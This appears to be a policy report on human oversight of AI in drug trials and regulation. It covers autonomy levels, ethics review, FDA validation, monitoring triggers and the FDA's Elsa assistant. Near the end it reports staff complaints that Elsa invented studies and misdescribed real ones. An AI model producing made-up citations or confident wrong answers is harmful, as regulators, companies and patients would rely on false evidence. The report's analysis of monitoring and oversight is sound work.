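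At the assistive and approval levels, the participant can raise an objection with the doctor in front of her. At the supervised level, an objection should move her case to the top of the doctor's list. At the autonomous level, the system normally runs without a person, so it has to bring one in when she objects. A company that has removed all its doctors cannot offer her a real way to object.

DIA Global Forum, a publication of a professional association for drug development, calls for clear ways for clinicians to override, challenge and escalate AI decisions, but doesn't mention similar ones for patients. For regulators, Hartung and colleagues suggest joint protocols for handling conflicts between an AI recommendation and human judgement, with a record of how each disagreement ended.

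Challenges also catch unnecessary restrictions much better than missed risks. A safe participant who has to stay overnight has good reason to complain, but someone the model wrongly rates as low-risk is probably pleased to go home and learns of the mistake only when she has the reaction. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe. No participant could tell from her own case that the model misses 60 per cent of reactions in her group.

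### A say for the people affected

WHO suggests that ethics committees include at least one representative of patients or of crowd workers, whom companies pay to label data. An inspector can easily confirm that a committee has such a member, but not that the member has any influence. Patient autonomy also gets little academic attention, and was the main topic of only 8.6 per cent of the 187 studies that Martinho and colleagues reviewed.

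Patients can contribute most where a technical setting depends on a value judgement. Suppose a more cautious setting would cut the Drug A model's missed reactions from five to two, but keep 150 safe participants overnight instead of 50. That is about 33 extra nights in hospital for each additional reaction caught. A statistician can calculate this figure but has no special authority to decide whether the extra nights are justified.

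Patients need a say earlier as people become less involved in individual cases. A nervous participant can tell a doctor who is making the decision that she would rather stay, but when the model decides alone, the sponsor has already made that choice for everyone by picking the setting.

Agencies' own use of AI also came up at the 2024 regulators' summit. Hartung and colleagues write that industry, health professionals and the public "may have different concerns" about it. These groups may also want different amounts of human involvement, although Hartung and colleagues don't claim this. A company waiting for approval loses money with each week of review, while a patient who will take the drug for years may prefer a slower, more thorough check.

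*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research* reports a survey of 1,010 people, of whom 67 per cent thought human involvement in trial documents for patients was very important and another 28 per cent thought it somewhat important. Respondents in the EU were less likely to choose "very important" than those in the US and UK. But "involvement" could mean writing the document or only approving a draft, so the answers don't show regulators which level of involvement the public wants.

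### How ethics committees review AI trials

Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the US, are independent groups that must approve most research on people before it starts. This timing suits AI badly because, according to WHO, problems such as bias often appear only during a study. WHO adds that committees often neglect continuing review because they lack the resources. Many members are volunteers without AI expertise. Some companies never submit their research, for example because they regard testing an algorithm as product improvement.

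WHO suggests that committees ask researchers for a risk classification with the reasons for it, assessments of the wider impact, and a description of the datasets, including the results of any bias tests. It does not prescribe which AI studies committees should review. The report excludes AI in drug discovery and development, which WHO covers separately, so it isn't clear how much of the advice is meant for a trial like Drug A's.

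One of its cases shows what a committee can miss. Researchers wanted to record 25 adolescents being treated for depression and related disorders, and have a company look for signs of illness in their voices. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings, and whether the algorithm might retain identifying data. These questions would have suited almost any study that shares data with a company. WHO adds questions the committee could have asked about whether the AI was likely to work, including whether the hypothesis was sound and whether results from 25 patients would apply to anyone else.

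Some US medical centres now review AI research in three stages. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a first stage in which researchers develop an algorithm on old, de-identified records and may not let it affect anyone's care. This work usually qualifies for a light review, but researchers need a new application or an amendment before going further. Reviewing in stages could save committees a lot of time. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* rated 62 of 114 AI trials with available consent documents as low risk, 49 as medium and only three as high.

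### Whether ethics is too vague to enforce

Critics are right that nobody can enforce a principle like "fairness" as written. Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation*, observe that the frameworks from WHO and other international bodies are deliberately general, and that institutions often fail to turn such guidance into working rules. To enforce fairness in the Drug A model, an inspector would need a measurable rule, such as a requirement that it miss no more than 15 per cent of reactions in any group.

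Questionnaires are the most common way to make principles more specific, and some developers want them. In a focus group reported in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, one participant asked for a checklist as "a good starting point". In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Jenko, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) wrote separate sets of questions for developers and for organisations that introduce AI. Reviewers also need criteria for judging the answers. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* criticises an earlier set of questions for ethics boards because it asked researchers to describe their system's transparency without giving reviewers criteria for an adequate answer. WHO also fears that researchers could use language models to word applications so as not to raise concerns.

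Thresholds are easier to enforce. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes that three consent errors, one ineligible participant or one undocumented change to the algorithm should trigger action by the ethics board. High-risk trials would be reviewed every three or six months instead of every year. These triggers are clear but ignore the size of the trial, and three consent errors are far more worrying among 30 children than among 3,000. They also cover only what someone chose to count, so a trial could avoid all three while its model missed most reactions in a small group.

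Duties give someone a reason to act on the results. Without them, a company can measure a 60 per cent miss rate and make no changes. WHO suggests that funders use their agreements to require researchers to identify AI risks, disclose known error rates and complete ethics training. A researcher who ignored these terms could lose the grant, even if no law covers the study.

There is little evidence that any of this protects patients. The pilot of the ethics board questions measured reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found an assessment. According to *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, the pilot didn't show that the questions changed any decisions or made participants safer. Nichol and colleagues' recommendations rest on expert agreement, which is a reasonable basis for choosing what to test but doesn't show whether they work.

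A more encouraging case comes from outside ethics review. A large US supplier of health records software released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. WHO reports that independent researchers found it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospital patients. The company disputed the findings but later changed the model's variables and its definition of when sepsis begins. Measuring the model's errors in real patients seems to have led to these changes, though the changes alone don't show that the new version saved lives.

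Ethics boards could test their own checks fairly cheaply. Researchers could plant flaws in trial protocols, such as a missing subgroup analysis or a consent form that omits the AI's role, and randomly assign boards to review them with or without the new questions. If the questions help, the boards that use them should catch more flaws.

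## How a system moves between levels

A company that has tested its model and its reviewers may want to let the software do more. The usual path starts with silent running, in which the software works on live cases but decision makers can't see its outputs. Next, a person approves each output before it takes effect. Later, the software acts without prior approval, and people review some of its actions afterwards. Good results at one stage are often weak evidence that the next will go well.

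### What each stage can show

Poursoltan and colleagues describe the evidence that hospitals can collect as they give AI different roles. The table adapts their scheme to the four levels.

| Stage | Level | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None yet | Accuracy on local patients, differences between groups, how many alerts staff would get | How people would react to the output |
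| Approval of each case | Approval | What reviewers change, and how long they take | How safe the software would be without them |
| Action with later review | Supervised | Whether the software refers the right cases, and whether staff find errors in time to correct them | Errors in cases that nobody reviews |
| Action without routine review | Autonomous | What happens to patients, and how much work is left for staff | Whether patients would have done better without the software, unless there is a comparison group |

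Silent running suits the Drug A trial unusually well. Every participant still stays in hospital for 24 hours, so the sponsor learns whether anyone the model rated as low-risk had the reaction. Once low-risk participants start going home early, the sponsor has to follow them up and may never hear about a mild reaction, so it should collect as much accuracy data as it can before then. But silent running can't show whether a doctor who sees "low risk" on a screen will examine the participant less carefully.

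Approval provides data about the reviewers but makes the model's accuracy harder to measure. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 20 of these deteriorations. The share of alerts that look correct then falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that staff could mistake this effect for drift, a change in performance as patients or data change. To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital needs to compare patients whose doctors receive them with patients whose doctors don't, ideally assigning patients to the two groups at random.

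Disagreements between reviewers and software are also hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human reviewers. Similarly, a reviewer may make few edits because the drafts are good or because the reviewer is not reading them closely. Independent experts therefore have to judge a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer and the software agreed.

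A sponsor deciding whether to remove the reviewer should look at the errors the model made before the reviewer corrected any. The easiest mistake is to remove the reviewer because the reviewed results were good. In the earlier example, the Drug A model missed five of 50 reactions, and a careful doctor caught three of those five. If the sponsor looked only at the two remaining errors and removed the doctor, it would send home five people who went on to have a reaction.

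Poursoltan and colleagues stress that the stages need not follow one another and that approval may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses, so systems need not all end up autonomous. Their scheme is a short proposal meant mainly for hospitals improving their own care, and they acknowledge that regulatory claims may need more standardised measurement. They didn't test whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients.

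### The FDA's five approaches to clinical confirmation

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices contains a similar sequence. After benchmark tests, a company would confirm that its device works in realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the device on inputs from past patients, adding synthetic ones where real data are scarce.
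2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs during live care, but the company records its outputs and hides them from staff.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge real cases, in blinded or unblinded reviews.
5. **Prospective study.** The company follows new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the company would choose an approach proportionate to the device's risk and justify its choice.

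Risk alone is a poor guide to that choice, because the approaches differ in how much they show about users. The first two don't involve users. Actors can show whether a chatbot asks sensible follow-up questions, but they aren't frightened or in pain. Clinicians who know they are judging a device may look harder for mistakes than a busy doctor would. Of the five approaches, only a prospective study in which people use the output can show how it changes decisions in ordinary care. A tool that drafts reports for a radiologist therefore needs a test with radiologists even if its risk is moderate. Shadow deployment is more informative for autonomous software, because no reviewer acts on the output, but it still doesn't show how patients respond.

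The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough to show performance, risk and "clinical workflow fit". The request is reasonable for performance but less so for workflow fit, because shadow deployment can show whether an alert would have arrived in time but not whether anyone would have read it.

Companies also need a standard to compare the device with. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability or reassure patients. The right comparison depends on the level of human involvement. If a doctor checks the output, the company should compare doctors working with and without the tool. If the tool is autonomous, the company should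 compare it with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be no care.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers all five approaches reasonable and notes that they have precedents with other devices. However, she criticizes the FDA for not discussing how companies should first set the design requirements that determine the pass marks. This omission is serious because a company that hasn't decided beforehand how many errors it would accept can describe almost any shadow run as a success.

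### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the company monitors it more closely after release. Crowell & Moring says this monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests against preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance.

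Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A study done months before launch measures one version of a device in one population, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring follows the version patients use and can catch failures nobody predicted. The trade would save Innolitics's clients money, but the argument is still a good one for chatbots, which no company can test on every question. Patients could also get useful tools sooner.

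The main objection is that monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 patients a week and gives two of them dangerous advice, while clinicians review 50 conversations chosen at random. The clinicians would have about a one in ten chance each week of seeing a dangerous conversation, so it would take them about ten weeks on average to see the first one. By then, about 20 patients would have received dangerous advice. Reviewing half the conversations would cut the average wait to less than two weeks, but clinicians would have to review 500 conversations a week instead of 50.

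Lenz points to earlier FDA guidance that offered a version of this option, allowing data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In her experience, the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Without the power to enforce monitoring, the FDA would be accepting less evidence before release with no way to ensure that the promised monitoring took place.

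Companies may also be unwilling to accept monitoring after release in exchange for looser requirements before it. The FDA had separately asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency received more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while industry groups opposed universal requirements and device companies preferred the existing rules. If the FDA relaxed its demands before release and didn't make monitoring compulsory, patients would be less protected. The FDA would also have to decide who does the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

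Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes concentrating extra monitoring on AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but errors found late in these devices also do the most harm, so they are poor candidates for weaker testing before release. Accepting weaker testing in exchange for more monitoring is much easier to defend for software that gives advice on poison ivy than for software that starts a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

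As a better compromise, the FDA could allow earlier release on condition that a clinician approves each output, and ask for full evidence before the company removes that step. This would protect patients only if the clinicians catch errors, so the company would first have to measure how often they do.

Starting narrowly has some precedent. According to Innolitics, in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol determines what happens, and a clinician supervises. This appears to conflict with a MedTech Dive report that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, unless UpDoc was not yet on sale.

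### Planned changes to a device

A device maker usually wants to keep improving its software after release. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises certain changes in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new submission for each one. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, what results the changes must achieve, and how it will control the risks. Crowell & Moring advise companies to start planning during product design, because companies have to submit the plan with their first application. The earliest plans date from 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

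These plans suit changes to a model. Suppose a company wants to retrain its X-ray software for a new type of scanner. It can commit to testing the new version on 2,000 images from that scanner, and to releasing it only if it misses no more than 3 per cent of collapsed lungs. Anyone can later check whether the company ran the test and met the limit.

A change to the human role is much harder to plan in this way. Suppose the same maker wants its software to send normal X-ray reports without a radiologist's approval once radiologists have edited fewer than 1 per cent of them for six months. That limit is just as precise, but radiologists can meet it by not reading the reports. Removing the approval also creates new ways to fail, such as a collapsed lung that nobody notices until the patient returns. The maker would need evidence from independent experts who reread the X-rays without seeing the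 drafts, and the FDA should review that evidence before the change.

The FDA took a similar view of a hypothetical skin-lesion app in its 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI software. The app's maker had a plan for improving the version that dermatologists used, but then wanted to offer a version directly to patients. The agency thought this needed a new review because it introduced risks that the plan hadn't considered.

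Hospitals can also change the human role without altering the device or its plan. If a hospital doubles the number of reports each radiologist approves, the approval may become a formality. A maker could at least specify the workload at which it tested the radiologists and require hospitals to report when they exceed it.

A draft US Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. This could speed up improvements to models. Lawmakers should specify whether removing a human approval counts as a software modification, since the removal may require changing only one setting.

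### Supplier updates and drift

Some changes don't start with the device maker. Arnold & Porter list three sources of change that the FDA is considering: the maker's own updates and retraining, a model that continues to evolve in use, and updates by the developer of an outside foundation model. The FDA's possible responses range from having the maker use its quality system to document the change, to requiring the agency's authorisation first.

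A maker can't seek authorisation for an update it doesn't know about. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect a supplier changing its model without notice. Nightly tests would probably catch a large change quickly, such as a model that started skipping abbreviated medicine names, provided the test records included some abbreviations. They could easily miss a small change, especially if the model's answers already vary from one run to the next. The maker would also need a way to return to the old version after a bad update.

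After an update, the maker could retest the device on the benchmarks it passed before release. This allows a fair comparison between versions, but public test questions may end up in a foundation model's training data and raise the new version's scores even if the device has not improved. Part of the test should therefore stay secret.

The original benchmarks are also nearly useless for detecting drift when the model hasn't changed. If a hospital starts treating much older patients, a fixed model will get the same score on the old test cases but do worse on the new patients. Only recent cases can reveal this, so the clinicians' sample reviews matter even when every benchmark result is good. Lenz notes a related gap in the FDA's quality rules, which require new verification after release when the design changes. Drift involves no design change, so a company could follow those rules and never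 retest.

### ReadyAI, VITAL and sandboxes

Three other proposals deal with when to accept an AI system. ReadyAI is a European project that plans to score AI tools for chemical risk assessment. VITAL is a method for validating agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out several steps) in drug development. Regulatory sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

ReadyAI began in May 2025 with 21 partners from nine institutions and will run until 2029. *Advancing the implementation of artificial intelligence in regulatory frameworks for chemical safety* (de Paula Souza, Blum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score will cover the quality of the training data, explainability, how well the developer measured uncertainty, and protection against overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. Some criteria will count more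 than others. The project plans to test the scoring system on case studies but has not published any scores.

A common score could save each agency from evaluating every tool from scratch. But a weighted total can hide a serious weakness, so essential criteria should be pass or fail. The planned criteria also cover only the tool, not how people use it. A toxicologist could use a high-scoring model as one source among several or accept its output without checking, and the score would be the same. ReadyAI could therefore help an agency decide whether to use a tool, but not whether to let it work with less supervision.

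*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) puts much more emphasis on independence. Its method is based on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. An assessor first defines the system's use and risk, then sets basic controls, tests its behaviour, and documents the evidence, including what would trigger a new validation.

Their most useful idea is to rate a system by its effective autonomy, meaning what it could plausibly do if its controls failed, rather than only by what its normal workflow permits. Suppose an agent's job is to rank hospitals for a clinical trial, but it also has a login that would let it send contracts. Its nominal role is to assist, but a fault or an attacker could make it send a contract. The company should either remove the login or assess the agent as one that can send contracts.

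Burugupalli and colleagues also rate a system's basic risk before counting human review, then test the review as one of the controls. This avoids the problem in the FDA's drug guidance, where a company might claim a lower risk because it has a human reviewer, even if that reviewer adds nothing.

VITAL covers the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. In one of its examples, an agent correctly reads a trial's requirements and finds past recruitment figures for each hospital. It then fails to pass on the hospitals' current capacity, so its ranking of the hospitals is misleading even though each component did its job. A person who approved only the final ranking would probably not notice.

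The method has little evidence behind it so far, and nobody has shown that it prevents errors. Burugupalli and colleagues, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, applied it themselves to four kinds of work, including choosing trial sites and fixing slow recruitment. They say others still need to test whether different assessors would reach the same results.

Sandboxes can produce evidence about real products sooner. The UK's medicines and devices regulator opened its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024 and chose five products for the first round, including a Philips tool for writing radiology reports. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The first round mainly produced lessons about how to test such products and where guidance is lacking. Five products are too few to show whether sandboxes make devices safer. The EU AI Act gives sandboxes a firmer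 role by requiring authorities to write an exit report, which the bodies that later assess the product should take into account.

A sandbox would be a good place to test a change of level. A company could run the same tool first with approval and then with later review, while the regulator tracked how many errors reached patients. The results might not carry over to a busy hospital, though, because staff who know a regulator is watching will probably check more carefully.

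### When a system should return to closer control

Before a company moves a system to another level, it should decide what would make it reverse the move. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest possible responses when an automated system performs badly, such as narrowing its scope, changing the oversight, suspending it or withdrawing it. They don't give numerical limits, so the triggers below are this report's suggestions.

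| Trigger | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors exceed a limit set in advance | A worse model, different patients or chance | A person approves every affected case |
| Overrides rise sharply | A worse model, or new staff who distrust it | Independent experts judge the disputed cases |
| Overrides fall almost to zero | A better model, or reviewers who have stopped checking | The company tests the reviewers with planted errors |
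| A new population or site | People unlike those in the tests | Silent running or approval for the new group |
| A supplier changes the model | Unknown effects on the finished product | The company keeps the old version until it has tested the new one |
| Trained staff leave | Too few people who can take over | The company narrows or suspends the software's work |

Error limits will sometimes produce false alarms. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A reviews the model after every 20 reactions and requires a doctor's approval again if the model missed four or more. If the true miss rate is still 10 per cent, each review has about a 13 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, so at least one is likely over 12 reviews. If the miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, a single review has only about a 59 per cent chance of raising an alarm. A stricter limit would catch more real problems but cause more false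 alarms. For a life-threatening reaction, the sponsor should accept many false alarms, since each one takes only some of the doctors' time.

Returning to closer control should also be quicker than moving away from it. One named person should be able to restore human approval at once, without first proving that the software is at fault. Removing approval again should require new evidence, because a good result after a bad one may be luck. The return can also be partial. If the trial starts to admit people with kidney disease, a doctor can approve their discharges while everything else stays the same.

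All of this depends on having people who can do the work. If the colonoscopy study was right that doctors became worse at finding growths without AI, a hospital may have staff with the right job titles who can no longer do the job well alone. If it can do so safely, the hospital could switch the software off for a day every few months and measure how well they manage. It should also have a fallback that doesn't depend on their skill. In the Drug A trial, if no competent doctor is available to check the model, every participant can stay in hospital for 24 hours, as they did before the sponsor had a model.

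## How regulators oversee AI in their own work

A device maker may have to ask the FDA before letting its software act without a doctor's approval, but the FDA can give its own software more to do without an outside regulator's agreement. Administrative law and White House rules on federal AI still limit the agency, though neither requires the kind of evidence that the FDA wants from companies.

### Elsa, HALO and the agents

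Elsa, the FDA's language-model assistant, spread quickly through the agency after its launch in June 2025. Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, said that about 1 per cent of staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and more than 80 per cent did by 2026, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. In December 2025, the FDA put voluntary use of Elsa at more than 70 per cent. These figures count users regardless of task, so a reviewer who shortens an email with Elsa counts the same as one who has it summarise a toxicology study.

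In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can analyse data, write documents and run custom agents. The agency also merged more than 40 systems for applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Staff previously had to upload documents to each chat, so they knew which documents the model had been given. If Elsa finds the files itself, a reviewer also has to check whether it found the right ones.

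AI could save reviewers a lot of time. At a 2026 conference reported by the law firm Skadden, FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review. They said that with Elsa, software searches a set of agency documents and passes the relevant text to the model, while a connection standard called the Model Context Protocol helps keep a record of the sources. Reviewers can use that record to see where a statement came from, but they still have to open the source to check whether Elsa read it correctly.

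In December 2025, the FDA introduced agentic tools for uses such as premarket reviews, inspections, safety surveillance and "review validation", and said staff could choose whether to use them. Some agents were still proofs of concept, including ones that process trial data and extract results from study reports, according to a conference programme from the American Statistical Association. Validation needs the most care of these uses, because an agent that checks a review drafted by a similar agent may make the same mistakes.

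The FDA's food programme also uses AI. According to Skadden, Steven Musser, a senior official there, described a pilot to detect signs of fraud and adulteration in shrimp, and tools that help assess a substance's toxicity from published studies. Musser warned that AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without considering which studies were better. This warning is too sweeping for current language models, which can criticise a study's design when asked, but it is still a good reason for a toxicologist to read the three papers.

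### Where the uses fall on the four levels

The FDA has not published enough detail to classify most of these uses with confidence, so the levels below are inferences.

| Use | Likely level | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa finds and summarises documents | Assistive | Whether the reviewer forms her own conclusion |
| Elsa drafts a review or letter, including its conclusion | Approval | Whether anything can leave the agency unsigned |
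| Agents carry out several steps of a review | Assistive or approval | Whether an agent can file or send anything by itself |
| AI redacts documents before public release | Approval or supervised | Whether a person clears each document |
| An agent processes adverse event reports | Supervised or autonomous | How many reports a person checks, and when |
| AI picks low-risk sites for one-day inspections | Assistive or approval | Whether staff choose from a list or accept one |

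The inspection pilot, announced in May 2026, could make its own errors hard to detect. If the software wrongly rates a dirty factory as low-risk, inspectors spend less time there and are less likely to discover that it is dirty. The FDA could check for such errors by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites rated low-risk.

The adverse event agent handles the most cases. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system for reports of harm from the products it regulates. ThinkTrends, the supplier, says the agent extracts information from emails, scans and handwritten forms, then classifies and codes it. The FDA receives six to seven million reports a year, or roughly 26,000 per working day. If the agent handled only a tenth of them and a person spent five minutes checking each, the FDA would need about 27 people checking full time, so full review is possible but expensive. Neither ThinkTrends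 nor the FDA's launch material gives the share of reports that people check.

The FDA describes the system's AI more modestly, as tools for redaction and digitisation. It warns on its public page that reports may be duplicated, incomplete or unverified, but doesn't mention that software might have misread a form. A researcher searching for a reaction would miss any report in which the agent had coded that reaction as something else.

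### What 98 per cent accuracy could mean

US agencies must release many of their records on request, but they can remove confidential commercial information first. FDA officials said at the conference that AI-assisted redaction was 98 per cent accurate. That figure is hard to interpret because Skadden's account doesn't explain what the officials counted.

Suppose a set of documents has 100,000 passages, of which 2,000 are confidential. If redaction software finds 98 per cent of the confidential passages, it misses 40. But if accuracy means the share of all passages that the software handles correctly, software that redacted nothing would also score 98 per cent while revealing all 2,000 confidential passages.

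A reviewer who only confirms the proposed redactions will not see passages the software missed, so someone also has to read at least a sample of the unmarked text before the agency releases the documents. Missed passages are harder to correct than excess redactions, because the agency can release more text later but cannot undo the disclosure of a manufacturing method to a competitor.

### Invented studies

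In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). When staff asked Elsa how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, its answers were wrong but worded confidently (Gizmodo, *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). Some other staff considered Elsa accurate and helpful, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (2025).

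Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Walsh accepted that Elsa, like other language models, could invent things. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

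The complaints are poor evidence about Elsa today. They came from a few people, and language models have improved a great deal since. But Makary's point that use is voluntary doesn't address them, because a company can't choose whether a reviewer summarises its application with Elsa.

In May 2026, the FDA went further, saying that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". If they did, the employee's complaint about lacking time would no longer apply. The claim is hard to reconcile with the time savings the agency reports, such as cutting administrative tasks in early pilots from ten days to 20 minutes. Those tasks may have needed little of the extensive checking that a long safety summary requires.

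Software can easily look up every cited study in a database and flag any that doesn't exist. Real studies that Elsa has misdescribed are much harder to catch, so reviewers should spend their time on those.

### Reasons, records and delegation

US administrative law already governs the decisions that FDA reviewers help to make, although it has no special rule for reviewers who use a chatbot. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. If the FDA refused to approve a drug because of a study that its chatbot, Elsa, had invented, the company would have a strong case for overturning the decision.

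The official who decides must also consider the evidence, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court accepted that assistants could sift and analyse it for her. An AI summary fits that role fairly well at the assistive level. But in a 1941 ruling in the same dispute, the Court said that judges should not normally question an official about how she reached her decision. A company may therefore never learn whether she read its study or only Elsa's summary.

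The agency's own file could fill that gap. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, requires staff to document the basis for significant decisions, including individual employees' recommendations and any important disagreements. The regulation doesn't mention AI, but the sensible reading is that the file should include any AI analysis a reviewer relied on, together with the model version and the documents it used. Staff wouldn't need to record minor uses, such as correcting grammar with Elsa.

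The law on delegation sets a firmer limit. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that officials can usually delegate their authority to subordinates, but need Congress's permission to delegate it to outsiders. Software is neither a subordinate nor an outsider, so if an AI agent approved or refused a drug and no official adopted the decision, a company could argue that nobody with legal authority had made one. The approval level is therefore probably the minimum for final decisions of this kind. However, an official's signature would satisfy the formal rule even if she hadn't read the file, so the law does little to ensure that she actually reviews it.

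Courts are also better at correcting wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, although AI errors that lead to wrongful approvals are more dangerous. A company has a strong reason to sue if the FDA refuses its drug, but not if the FDA approves it because Elsa missed a safety problem. Other people may be unable to sue over the approval. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because the doctors and groups who sued neither used nor prescribed it and had not shown that the rules injured them.

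### The rules for high-impact government AI

The White House's rules come closer to regulating the software itself. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, on AI in federal agencies. It defines AI as high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. The one-year deadline to comply has passed. HHS (2025) has a compliance plan that covers the FDA.

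Few systems face these requirements. HHS listed nearly 450 AI uses in its latest inventory and rated only two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department also downgraded several systems it had earlier considered high-impact. The FDA's list of uses grew by 148 per cent in a year, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis reported in Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*.

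Many of the low ratings are probably right, since a tool that schedules meetings poses no safety risk. But the phrase "principal basis" creates the same loophole as "model influence" in the FDA's drug guidance. An agency can cite a human reviewer's involvement to avoid testing how much the reviewer depends on the AI.

Outsiders can do little about a doubtful rating, because memos of this kind direct agencies and generally give companies or patients no right to sue. Outsiders can at least see in the public inventory that a use exists. Companies don't have to publish even that about their internal tools.

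### Trade secrets inside one platform

Companies send the FDA their manufacturing methods and unpublished trial results. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids officials from revealing trade secrets outside the department, with few exceptions, and a federal employee who discloses them without authority may be committing a crime. Skadden adds that the FDA is not allowed to use one sponsor's application when reviewing another's.

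The FDA says that Elsa does not train on companies' data. This prevents a model from memorising a secret and repeating it later, but HALO creates a different risk. Suppose a reviewer asks Elsa why a company's tablet might break down in humid storage. If Elsa finds the answer in a rival's file and the reviewer includes it in a question to the company, she reveals the rival's secret, even though no model has trained on it and she may not have noticed where the answer came from.

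Officials described controls that limit access between FDA centres, such as those for drugs and biological products. These controls would not keep information about two rival tablets separate, because the same centre reviews both. The record of sources could reveal a leak between them, but only afterwards and only if someone checked. It would be safer for Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, to search only the application under review and public documents, unless a supervisor opened another file for a stated reason. However, reviewers sometimes need to notice that several drugs of one type cause the same harm, and this limit would make that harder.

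### The EMA and its network

The EMA began with advice to staff. Its 2024 principles on language models, written with the national medicines agencies, include taking care over what data to enter, continuing to learn and knowing whom to ask about problems. For an assessor, taking care over data mainly means not pasting a company's confidential file into a public chatbot. The principles are not binding, and each national agency can set its own rules.

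The EMA and the national agencies also published a joint AI workplan in 2023, which covers guidance, tools, training and experiments. They later made it part of a wider data workplan that runs to 2028. Outsiders can therefore see what the agencies intend to do and ask about delays, which is harder with the FDA's announcements of finished products. But a workplan is not evidence that a tool works. For example, an assessor who searches past advice with Scientific Explorer needs to know how often the tool misses a relevant case.

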